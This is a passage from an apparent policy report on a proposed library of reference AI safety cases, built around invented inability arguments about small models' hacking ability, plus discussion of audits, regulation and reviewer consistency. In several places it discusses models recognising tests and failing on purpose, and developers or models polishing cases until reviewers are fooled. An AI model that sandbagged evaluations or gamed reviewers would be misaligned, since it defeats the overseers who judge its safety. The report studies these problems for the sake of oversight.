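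This answers the NASA examples fairly well. Reviewers would reject both the argument with the worthless evidence and the one with the incomplete hazard list before calculating anything. If they were 85 per cent confident in the hazard list and 90 per cent confident in the rest, the new method would give 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5 per cent, which is at least plausible.

However, the reply relies on reviewers to judge correctly whether each claim is true, and a library is meant to improve that judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby also recognise that a logical check can't show which of several accepted claims is the weakest. Finding that claim seems to be the best use for the numbers. NCC Group likewise says such calculations are for exploring trade-offs, not delivering a verdict. A reference case could use them to point reviewers to weak claims and still give its verdict in words.

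### Forty failed tasks

The following example is invented, apart from the arithmetic. A company wants its 200 office staff to use a small model called Wren for help with their computers. Wren can run commands on the user's machine. The hazard is that an employee, or a thief with an employee's password, uses Wren to break into the company's other machines.

The company will accept Wren if it succeeds at fewer than one in ten routine intrusion tasks. A real company would have to defend that limit, but reviewers need some standard for judging the remaining risk.

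The testers have a bank of 400 practice machines, each with a different common weakness. They pick 40 at random, and Wren fails to break into any of them. If *p* is the chance that Wren succeeds at a task from the bank, the chance that it fails all 40 is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. The largest *p* that would still produce this result 5 per cent of the time is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

The result puts Wren's success rate below about 7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound applies only to tasks and conditions like those in the test, and it doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that Wren is safe. Somebody still has to argue that the office resembles the test.

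The tasks also have to be independent. If the 40 tasks were really eight puzzles, each in five nearly identical versions, the testers would have only eight separate results, and the limit would rise to about 31 per cent. Repeated attempts also increase the chance of success. If Wren had a 7 per cent chance on each independent attempt, someone who tried ten times would have about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

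The library publishes two cases based on this result. Both make the same claim, that someone in this office who makes up to ten attempts with Wren will succeed at fewer than one in ten tasks of the kind in the bank. Only the effort to draw out Wren's ability differs:

| | Sound version | Flawed twin |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Attempts at each task | Ten | One |
| Tools | The same commands that staff can use | A chat window only |
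| Fine-tuning | Testers also trained a copy on solved examples, and it failed all 40 tasks | None |
| Refusals | None, because testers used copies that they had trained not to refuse | 22, which testers counted as failures |
| Check on the tasks | A stronger model solved 31 of the 40 with the same equipment | None |
| Verdict | Adequate | Inadequate |

The reasoning in the sound version passes because the company claims only what its tests support. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can choose between a strong claim that deserves less confidence and a weaker claim that deserves more. If the company had claimed that Wren posed no cyber risk at all, the same 40 results would have been far too little evidence. The evidence passes because the testers gave Wren every reasonable chance to succeed, and the stronger model's success shows that the tasks were solvable and the equipment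 worked. The remaining risk is within the company's limit, and the conclusion is well supported.

The record also includes a dissent from one of the seven reviewers, who would have rejected the case because a thief might try a hundred times instead of ten. The other six relied on records showing that the office's monitoring locks an account after a few failed break-ins, but the dissenter thought those records covered too few incidents. A trainee could reasonably reject the case for the same reason, but one who rejects it because they think 40 tasks can never be enough has misunderstood the arithmetic.

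The verdict applies only to this version of Wren, with these tools, for staff of this office, under this monitoring. It expires after twelve months, or earlier if testers discover a much better way to draw out a small model's abilities.

The flawed twin fails on reasoning because it argues from ignorance. Its testers found no sign that Wren could break into a machine, but they had barely tested for it. In Gohar and colleagues' terms, the defeater concerns the validity of the evidence. The refusals alone defeat the case. A refusal shows that Wren was unwilling to do a task as worded, not that it was unable to, so only 18 of the tasks tested its ability. Eighteen failures show only that the success rate is below about 15 per cent, which is above the company's limit.

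A reviewer can also point to a published standard instead of personal taste. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU code's rule that testers must use methods that are at least state of the art and that match both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. The rule probably wouldn't bind the developer of a model as small as Wren, but the flawed twin clearly falls short of it.

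The twin's entry for remaining risk reads "cannot be judged". Its conclusion is still well supported, but by the tests in the other case, which concerns the same model. An auditor who approves the twin because Wren is obviously harmless is right about Wren but wrong to approve the argument. An auditor who checks only the 7 per cent calculation will approve both cases, because the arithmetic is correct in each.

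### A third model

The developer now offers the company a larger model, Heron, also invented. Heron also fails all 40 tasks, in tests as thorough as those in the sound version and with the same tools. But Heron can also browse the web, and the company wants to offer it to customers as well as staff. The developer argues that reviewers should accept Heron because they found Wren's case adequate.

The four conditions that European railway law sets for a reference system are useful for examining this. The law doesn't apply to AI models, and using its conditions here is a proposal.

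Wren must first have proved acceptably safe in use, and must still qualify for approval today. A favourable verdict on Wren's safety case doesn't show that it has been safe in use. If Wren has worked in the office for fourteen months without a known break-in, that is some evidence of safety, provided the company has been looking for break-ins. The twelve-month verdict has also expired, so somebody would need to check whether Wren still passes with the latest testing methods. The company hasn't met this condition yet, but it probably could with some work.

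Heron's functions and interfaces must be similar to Wren's, but the browser makes them different. With it, Heron could look up instructions for a weakness it doesn't understand, or download a program that exploits it. None of the 40 tasks tested that. The developer could repeat the tests with the browser switched on, but the result would be new evidence about Heron that doesn't rely on Wren's verdict.

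The operational conditions differ because of the new users. The company knows its 200 employees and can discipline them, whereas a customer might be a skilled criminal with dozens of accounts. The majority accepted Wren partly because the office locks accounts after a few failed break-ins, but this monitoring doesn't cover the networks a customer might attack.

The last condition concerns the environment, which on a railway might mean ice or heat. For Heron, the nearest equivalent is probably the network where it works and the people who defend that network. This condition holds for the staff, since the office network hasn't changed, but fails for the customers. The test environment also differs from the real one in a way that has no parallel in train doors, because a model may recognise the tests, as Anthropic acknowledged of its own models in August 2026, and fail all 40 on purpose.

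Heron may still be safe enough, but Wren's verdict doesn't show that it is. The developer would need other evidence to address each difference, as with the train doors on the mountain line.

### Changing only the weights

Suppose the company drops the customers and the browser. Heron would then do the same job as Wren, for the same people and with the same tools. The main remaining difference would be its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. The two models got the same score, but that doesn't show that they are equally harmless.

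Two models that both fail all 40 tasks might not be equally capable. A model with a true success rate of 0.1 per cent would fail them all about 96 per cent of the time, but a model twenty times as likely to break into a computer, with a rate of 2 per cent, would still do so about 45 per cent of the time. Heron's own 40 failures put its rate below about 7 per cent, so the company can make a good case for Heron by applying the structure of Wren's argument to Heron's results. It can't assume that the verdict on Wren also applies to Heron.

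The same applies when a developer updates Wren itself. On European railways, any new or modified element requires a risk assessment, however minor the change, according to *Clarification note on safe integration* (2022) from ERA, the EU's rail agency. An engineer who replaces a train's doors can leave the brakes alone and concentrate on where the doors connect to other parts. But further training changes weights that contribute to many of a model's abilities, so an update meant to make Wren more polite might also make it better or worse at intrusion. The effect would probably be small, but repeating the 40 tasks is an easy way to check.

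The EU code already lets a developer skip independent outside testing if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The comparison covers benchmark results and characteristics such as architecture, and usually only the company that built both models has this information. The rule is sensible for nearly identical models, but a benchmark on which Wren and Heron both score zero would show very little about how similar they are.

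### When a verdict carries over

A favourable verdict can carry over if nothing the argument depends on has changed. Suppose a second office installs the same version of Wren before the verdict expires, with the same tools, similar staff and the same monitoring. A reviewer should confirm those facts but needn't repeat the 40 tasks. The verdict can usually also carry over if something has only been removed, such as one of Wren's commands, as long as no safeguard relied on it.

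The reasons for an unfavourable verdict apply more widely than the reasons for a favourable one. The flawed twin fails because a weak search that finds nothing is poor evidence, whatever the model. An auditor who finds the same inference in a case about Heron can reject that step without asking how closely Heron resembles Wren. She shouldn't reject the whole case if it contains better evidence elsewhere.

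In most other situations, only the questions carry over. From the Wren pair, a reviewer of almost any inability argument could take these:

- Did the testers give the model the tools and the number of attempts that a real user would have?
- Did they count refusals as failures?
- Did anything else solve the tasks with the same equipment?
- Are the tasks really independent, and do they resemble the harm in the claim?
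- Could the model have recognised the test and failed on purpose?

A reviewer could put all this together in five steps:

1. Judge the new case alone, and write down the verdict and the reasons.
2. Choose the closest reference case and list every difference in the system, its tools, its users, its setting and the way the testers worked.
3. For each difference, find the claims in the reference case that depend on whatever has changed.
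4. Keep the old verdict on claims that no difference affects. For the others, keep only the question and ask the developer for new evidence.
5. Compare the result with the verdict from the first step, and explain any change of mind.

Reviewers are most likely to disagree at the third step. Suppose Heron's browser can open only the company's own help pages. One reviewer might call this a new tool, while another might say that it gives Heron nothing it could use in an attack. Reviewers can't use the Wren pair to settle this, because neither case involves a browser. If reviewers keep disagreeing about the same kind of difference, the library's editors should write the next reference case about it.

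## Copying, gaming and outdated examples

Developers would also read the library's cases and learn what reviewers look for, which could make judgement worse. They might copy an accepted case without checking that it fits their own system, or imitate one to hide a weakness. Reviewers might approve whatever resembles an accepted case, and both groups might keep using a case after the technology has changed. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from oil companies, military aircraft and disputes among safety engineers.

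### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP and four other oil companies had each submitted a spill response plan of more than 500 pages with their applications to drill in deep water, according to the Press Herald.

A subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce held a hearing that June, transcribed in *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2010). One contractor had written all five plans, and the subcommittee's chairman put the overlap between them at 90 per cent. Four plans discussed how to protect walruses, which don't live in the Gulf. Three gave a phone number for the same marine scientist, who had died in 2005.

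The references to walruses did no harm and helped to expose the copying. The passages about losing control of a well were more serious. ExxonMobil's matched BP's almost word for word, and both promised little more than to activate the plan and assemble a team of experts. In its press release *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, the campaign group PEER complains that the federal government approved BP's plan even though the plan had no information on coping with a deepwater blowout.

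Some of the overlap was legitimate, because it makes sense for companies that drill in the same sea to hire the same specialists. But all five relied on the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant, stored in one town in Mississippi, so an official who read the plans one at a time could have counted that stock five times.

These were response plans rather than safety cases, and the contractor reused its own text. A public library would let anyone copy accepted text, so a mistake in it could spread further.

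The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, after leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe, is an example of a subtler problem. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, looks back on his 2009 review of the accident. The aircraft's manufacturers had spent four years preparing the RAF's safety case without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. The safety case left 40 per cent of the risks without proper mitigation, including the one that killed the crew.

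In the review's summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He also found that military safety cases in general tended to follow one mechanical format, and that some consultancies had even had secretaries prepare them. People can follow a formula and assume the answer without copying any text, so software that compares texts would miss these faults, although it would have caught the oil companies.

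Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. He wanted them shorter, written in-house with a major role for operators and maintainers, and renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. An AI developer could likewise ask the staff who run a system to check each passage borrowed from a reference case. They would probably notice a passage that obviously didn't apply to their system, but they might share their employer's belief that the system is safe.

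Stålhane and Myklebust interviewed experts at 17 companies and organisations. They call relevant examples important for writing a new safety case and suggest looking through old ones for inspiration, but warn of danger if reuse becomes "too mechanistic". This is their own advice, drawn from the interviews, and they don't measure how often mechanical reuse does damage. Only six of the 17 mentioned reuse or argument patterns.

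The library could require writers to mark every borrowed passage and state which fact about their own system makes it true. A reviewer could then check a random sample. If a case has 100 borrowed passages and five don't fit, a sample of 20 will include at least one misfit about 68 per cent of the time:

1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.68

That is a decent result for a fifth of the work, provided the reviewer can recognise a misfit. The sample can't reveal a hazard that the new case omits because the original didn't have it. To find such a hazard, somebody has to do a fresh hazard analysis before consulting the library.

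### Looking for support

Nancy Leveson, who invented STPA, advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill when many people were recommending safety cases as the solution. She argued against them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her reasons in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a post to a mailing list of safety engineers.

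Leveson's main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence to support what one already believes. Someone asked to show that a system is safe will concentrate on evidence that it is. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she adds that people can find an argument for the safety of any system, even a dangerous one. She thinks reviewers have the same bias as writers.

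Leveson also doubts that regulators could master every type of argument an applicant might choose, and asks whether they simply accept the ones that sound good. By her figures, Norway had about 100 specialists overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. With about 58 installations each, American inspectors would be strongly tempted to approve anything that looked familiar. She would prefer prescriptive rules based on past experience, as in civil aviation.

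Safety-case researchers mostly concede that confirmation bias is a real problem. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins count it among the credible criticisms of safety cases, though they reject some others for resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project. Hobbs reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

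Wilkinson and Leveson disagree about whether the bias counts against safety cases in particular. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replies that the bias is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much weight on challenging the cases they receive. He argues that prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, because they imply that a company will be safe if it follows them. He also finds no support for Leveson's statement that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases, and thinks she relied too heavily on Nimrod. Wilkinson spent ten years at Britain's safety regulator and helped design Australia's, so he was defending his own work. Leveson also had a stake, because she had a rival method to promote. Wilkinson's reply about challenging cases holds only where the regulator has enough capable staff to do so, which was part of Leveson's point.

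Leveson replied on the mailing list that following a required process isn't subject to confirmation bias, because nobody has to select the evidence. That seems too strong, since an engineer who completes every step of a hazard analysis still decides which hazards are credible, and an official can tick off the steps without asking whether they were the right ones.

White (2014), who has written several safety cases, accepts in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that an author starts out intending to argue that the system is safe, but describes evidence about a train's door release that overturned the intended claim. Another contributor to the paper, who had taught logic for decades, had seen no systematic sign of confirmation bias in people trained to assess arguments. Both are reports from experience, but students marking an exercise have no stake in the answer. The X-ray readers whose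 findings varied with their clients were also trained, and many were experienced.

Nobody in this dispute tested whether examples of accepted cases make the bias worse, but they plausibly could. Suppose a reviewer notices a doubtful step of a kind that is twice as common in flawed cases as in sound ones. If nine in ten of the cases she has studied were sound, she might start with odds of 1 to 9 that this one is flawed. The doubtful step doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or an 18 per cent chance, and she may well let it pass. If half the cases she has studied were flawed, she might start from even odds, and the same step would raise the chance to 67 per cent.

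A library with only accepted cases would be the worst for this, and METR's verdicts on Anthropic's reports are favourable often enough to come fairly close to that. Adding rejected cases would help, but including as many rejected cases as accepted ones could make reviewers too suspicious if most real submissions are sound. The library's maintainers should tell reviewers that the mix was chosen for training and isn't an estimate of how often developers are wrong.

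Another remedy is to have someone argue the opposite. Stålhane and Myklebust suggest a "negative safety case" that begins with the claim that the system is unsafe if certain things happen. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a similar "countercase", which argues that the top claim is false. It also recommends searching for defeaters throughout the work and documenting the search, because outside reviewers are a good defence against bias but usually arrive near the end.

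Barrett and colleagues apply that method to frontier AI, and treat a safety case as incomplete until the team has either dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording these decisions and tries it out in two case studies from different fields. A reference case could include the countercase and the completed cards, so that a trainee sees the argument against the system at the same length as the argument for it.

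People can use all these devices without making a serious effort to find problems. For example, a developer's staff could fill in thirty cards about minor doubts and dismiss every one. A critic is more likely to find something that matters if the developer can't choose, pay or remove her, but a library alone doesn't provide that independence.

### Writing to resemble an accepted case

Suppose a developer reads that the flawed twin of the invented Wren case failed because its testers made only one attempt at each task and counted refusals as failures. The developer could repeat its own tests with ten attempts at each task and a copy of the model trained not to refuse, which is what the library is meant to encourage. Or it could keep the old results, call the testing "extensive" and leave out the number of refusals. Its case would then look more like an accepted one, but nobody would have learned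 anything new about the model.

There is no record of anyone gaming a library of reference cases, but companies have had similar motives when producing safety cases. Haddon-Cave describes consultants who padded military safety cases to justify their invoices and tended to give customers whatever answer they wanted. Stålhane and Myklebust observe that a safety case often serves to clear the company of blame, which puts its author in the role of a defence lawyer. Leveson reported that some American companies promoting safety cases wanted to escape strict procedures and write anything they liked. Her evidence was the calls she received after publishing her paper, so it doesn't show how common this was.

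A language model could make imitation much cheaper. It could read the whole library, draft a case in the same style and revise it until an automated reviewer approved. If that reviewer wrongly accepts a flawed draft 5 per cent of the time, and its mistakes on different drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 drafts gets through is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Real drafts would share many features, so the true figure could be far lower. The developer needn't intend to deceive anyone. It might think it was improving the explanation while the process selected whichever wording best hid the flaw. The danger is greater if the model awaiting release also writes the case.

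Hidden test cases would show whether reviewers, human or automated, can judge an argument they haven't seen before, but not whether a particular developer's submission is honest. The cases would not stay hidden, because candidates tell each other about them. If each examination draws ten cases at random from a stock of 40, about 90 per cent of the stock will have appeared after eight examinations. The editors would therefore have to keep writing new cases. They could publish the old ones with their verdicts, which would also let outsiders challenge those verdicts.

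Seeded flaws could test for gaming more directly. An editor could take one sound case and one flawed case, and ask a language model to rewrite each in the style of an accepted example without changing the evidence. Different reviewers would judge the four versions. If they rejected the plain flawed case 80 per cent of the time and the polished one only 50 per cent, the style would be misleading them. If they also accepted the polished sound case more often than the plain one, clear writing would be helping both good and bad arguments, and the library would have to teach reviewers to tell good arguments from bad ones regardless of style. Editors could test only for tricks they had thought of.

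Publishing rejected cases carries a risk that publishing accepted ones doesn't, because the reasons for each rejection help reviewers spot flaws but also help dishonest writers hide them. The library should publish them anyway, because honest developers need them too and the common flaws are hardly secret. It can reduce the harm by attaching to each one a list of facts that every case of that type must disclose, such as the number of refusals and of attempts at each task. If a developer leaves out a number, the gap will be obvious, and making one up is a lie, which is riskier than writing vaguely.

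Even then, the reviewer is reading what the developer chose to write. METR got Anthropic to revise parts of its pilot report by asking how the company had trained the model, and polished writing could not have substituted for an answer. Developers gain much less from imitation when reviewers can question staff, inspect raw results and repeat a few tests. But developers mostly control that access, and repeating tests is slow and expensive.

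### When leading models learned to break in

In 2024 a developer could plausibly use Goemans and colleagues' template to make an inability argument about hacking, even for a leading model. That argument does not hold for today's leading models.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra on a simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately planted a way in. It published the results on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra also solved the test. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to the institute's blog post on the results.

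The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with the models. But an inability argument has to hold without safeguards, so this is the right way to test one. The institute also notes in its post that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A developer might therefore still argue that its model couldn't break into a well-defended power grid, but it would need much harder tests than the puzzles in the 2024 template to show that.

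In spring 2026, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* described GPT-5.5 as only the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. By December two models had solved the institute's hardest test, and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the speed of progress had caught the institute off guard. If a library had accepted an inability argument about leading models in January 2026 and set it to expire after twelve months, the argument would still have been in date in December despite this progress.

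One release can be enough. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

If a developer had set its limit at 30 per cent of the hard challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed by 13 percentage points and its successor would have failed by nine. The template assumes that a model that can't help with easy attacks can't help with harder ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores weaken that assumption, because it did no better on the easy challenges than on the hard ones, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

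None of this makes an old verdict on an old model wrong. The weights of a 2024 model haven't changed, and an argument that it can't hack may still be sound. Other things it depends on may have changed, though, such as the tools people connect to the model or the methods testers use to draw out its abilities. A verdict can also be right about its own model while having become a poor guide to any current one. An expiry rule would therefore need to track several things separately:

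| What changes | What to watch for | What lapses |
|---|---|---|
| The system | New weights, tools, users or monitoring | The verdict on every claim that depends on the change |
| Testing methods | A method that clearly raises the scores of similar models | The entry on evidence, until testers repeat the tests |
| The test | Tasks that have leaked into training data, or no longer resemble real attacks | The test's use as evidence in new cases |
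| Leading models | A release that crosses the limit in the case | The case's use as a comparison for leading models |
| The outside world | An incident, a new kind of attacker or a failed safeguard | The entry on remaining risk |

The jump from 14 to 63 per cent suggests a stricter rule for new models. Every new release of a leading model should need its own tests, however weak its predecessor was. A verdict on the current model could safely cover the next release only if the current score were below the limit by more than the largest likely jump. A recent jump was 49 points, so with a limit of 30 per cent, no score could be low enough.

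Tracking works only if the library records what each claim depends on. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* warns that many safety cases leave their assumptions unstated, so it takes investigation to find out what a change affects. Only eight of the 17 companies that Stålhane and Myklebust interviewed kept a record of how the product and its safety case were connected. A reference case should list each claim's dependencies from the start, since nobody may remember them two years later.

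Someone also has to do the monitoring. If every major release suspended half the library, the editors might spend all their time on renewals or start renewing cases without reading them. They could save work by clearly labeling expired cases and keeping them for training. For example, reviewers can still learn to ask about refusals from the flawed Wren twin when Wren itself is obsolete.

The library would also need to replace cases built on kinds of argument that developers no longer use. OpenAI now relies on safeguards, and reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that try to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. To judge that figure, an auditor has to ask who made the attempts, how many times a real attacker could try, and what happens after the 8.5 per cent that get through. Cases arguing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities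 would give her little practice at this, even if the library's verdicts on them were all correct.

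## Who would keep the library and what force it would have

Somebody would have to decide when each verdict expires, and whether auditors must follow the ones still in force. No existing body has that authority over everyone who judges AI safety arguments. They work under separate arrangements, which stood like this in early December 2026:

| Arrangement | Who judges | Defines an adequate argument? | Defines a qualified judge? |
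|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board | No | No |
| Illinois law SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Apparently not | Apparently only as independent |
| California laws SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered auditors | Not yet | Not yet |
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office, helped by outside evaluators | Partly | Partly |
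| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Six METR staff | No | No, it names the organisation |
| OpenAI's agreements with assessors | Four outside organisations | No | No, they name the organisations |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | A dissenting colleague, then senior leaders | Partly | By job title |

### Pledges and laws

Under the White House accord of September 2026, auditors answer a narrower question than a safety case has to answer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: a company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee oversees all of this. An auditor could truthfully report that every control works as designed even if the company's models are still too dangerous to release.

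Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

The timetable is also odd. The six companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but Stan reports that they have until 31 January to put in place minimum internal standards for their controls. Some auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check against.

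Illinois law requires annual independent audits of frontier AI and sets rules on access, record-keeping and publication, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), puts the first audits in 2028. Developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but the law appears to set no test for whether an argument for a model's safety is good enough.

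One new California law prohibits anyone outside a state registry from offering or conducting an AI audit, and another asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditing organisations. Virginia has told a commission to recommend how to license them. A registry identifies auditors without testing their judgment, so California's working groups are a natural place to propose a common examination. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

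The EU code comes closest to requiring a safety case. Before putting a covered model on the market, a company that has signed the code must normally send the AI Office a report that justifies in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable. The report must also state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The code calls for outside evaluators who know the relevant field, have experience testing models and protect sensitive information, but includes no test of whether they can spot a bad argument.

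In May, OpenAI (2026) published one framework explaining how its practices align with both the EU code and California's law on frontier AI. EU and California officials could read this same document and judge it differently. If both had first judged the same dozen reference cases, they would know whether the disagreement came from their laws or from how they read the document.

The US government also reviews some models before release, under a voluntary framework that an executive order called for in June. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials wouldn't give details. Outsiders therefore can't tell what standard the government applies.

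### Assessors inside the companies

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

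These assessors can learn things that aren't in a finished report. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. He also worries that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their friends.

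The models may treat insiders differently too. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the answers tended to be more cautious when the person asking appeared to work for an AI company. An embedded assessor might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

Embedding assessors does not by itself make their standards agree. METR works at both companies and may apply the same standard at each, but that standard would be METR's own. Krywko found that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

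### OpenAI's written dissent

OpenAI has gone furthest in describing how a company should judge its own arguments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) The paper treats full safety cases as a goal, because new abilities emerge at each level and make aviation's rigour hard to match.

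The procedure is more specific than the standard. According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the argument must cover alignment training, containment of the model and live monitoring. A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and presents both in a dissent report. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can stop the run.

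The dissent and the reply would be excellent material for a library because they record what a capable critic objected to before anyone knew how the training would turn out. OpenAI plans to publish findings from its investigations into serious misalignment incidents, but the dissents apparently go only to people inside the company and to auditors.

The vetoes make the process stricter without making the reviewers agree. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each would veto 60 per cent of flawed arguments and 10 per cent of sound ones. The chance that at least one vetoes is:

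flawed argument: 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94

sound argument: 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

That may be a good trade-off when a mistake could be catastrophic. But real colleagues share information and pressures, so they would miss more flawed arguments together than this calculation suggests.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can also see the documents. Fortune (2025) reported that officials in California and Delaware made oversight by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a key part of the agreements that let the company restructure. This gives the committee some backing from outside the company, but the agreements don't supply a common standard for judging a safety case either.

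### How far a verdict should bind

The weakest option is to use reference cases only as training material. An auditor would practise on the Wren pair, two invented cases about whether a small office model could break into computers, and would then judge real submissions as she thought best. Developers would keep almost all their flexibility, since they could still argue in any way they liked. The gain in consistency would depend on whether auditors did the exercises and retained what they learned. Two auditors could pass the same course and still reach opposite verdicts on a real case, with no rule for deciding which verdict should prevail.

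A regulator could go further and treat a reference case as an accepted way to comply. The FAA does something similar when it recognises ARP4761 as an acceptable process. If the regulator accepted Wren's testing method, a developer that gave its model ten attempts per task, removed refusals and showed that the tasks were solvable would not have to defend those choices. It could use another method if it showed that the method was at least as good.

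Auditors would then find it harder to reject a standard method because of personal taste, but developers would have a reason to avoid better methods that nobody had approved yet. The acceptance would also need an expiry date, and it should cover only the method, not its result for Wren.

Binding precedent is the strongest option. An auditor would have to follow an earlier verdict unless she could show that the new case differed in a relevant way. Similar cases would get the same verdict more often, but much of the disagreement would then be about which cases are similar. European railway law comes closest to this, but a railway company relies on a system that has proved safe in use, whereas a reference case may rest only on expert opinion.

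Whether binding verdicts would help depends on how often they are right. Suppose 70 per cent of auditors would correctly reject a certain flawed argument and 30 per cent would accept it. Two auditors chosen at random would agree 58 per cent of the time:

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

A binding verdict raises that to 100 per cent. If the verdict is correct, it also removes the 30 per cent error rate, but if it is wrong, every auditor makes the mistake. On arguments like this one, binding verdicts therefore improve accuracy only if the library is right more than 70 per cent of the time. They are most attractive where individual auditors do badly and the library's experts do well, which a trial could measure.

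A sensible first step would be to make only some reasons for rejection binding. For example, a regulator could rule that nobody may count a model's refusal to do a task as proof that it can't do the task. Developers would lose only an argument that doesn't work. Binding approvals would be much riskier, because approvals carry over to fewer systems than rejections do.

### The precedent in computer security

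Governments and companies have shared evaluation documents for computer products since the late 1990s, under an international standard called the Common Criteria. The key document is the protection profile, which sets out the security that a type of product needs, such as a firewall or a smart card, without naming any particular product. It works like this:

1. A group of buyers, makers or officials writes the profile, listing the threats, the assumptions about the product's surroundings and the security requirements.
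2. A company writes a "security target" that explains how its own product meets the profile.
3. A licensed laboratory, which the company usually pays, tests the product against that document.
4. A national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

Since a revision in 2014, countries that belong to the scheme have generally recognised one another's certificates only up to the second of seven assurance levels, unless the laboratory used a profile that experts from several countries had written together. The members evidently trust a shared profile more than a general level of thoroughness, although that doesn't show how much shared profiles improve agreement between laboratories.

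A protection profile is closer to a template than to a reference case, but the history of one still shows what can go wrong when a shared document has force. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a certificate in 2002 against the *Controlled Access Protection Profile*, which the US National Security Agency had written. The profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community", so even a correct certificate was little evidence that a server could withstand criminals on the internet. Someone who saw only the certificate might not have realised this.

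A public verdict on an AI system should therefore state its main assumptions in the same sentence. The verdict on Wren could be "adequate for supervised staff, up to ten attempts".

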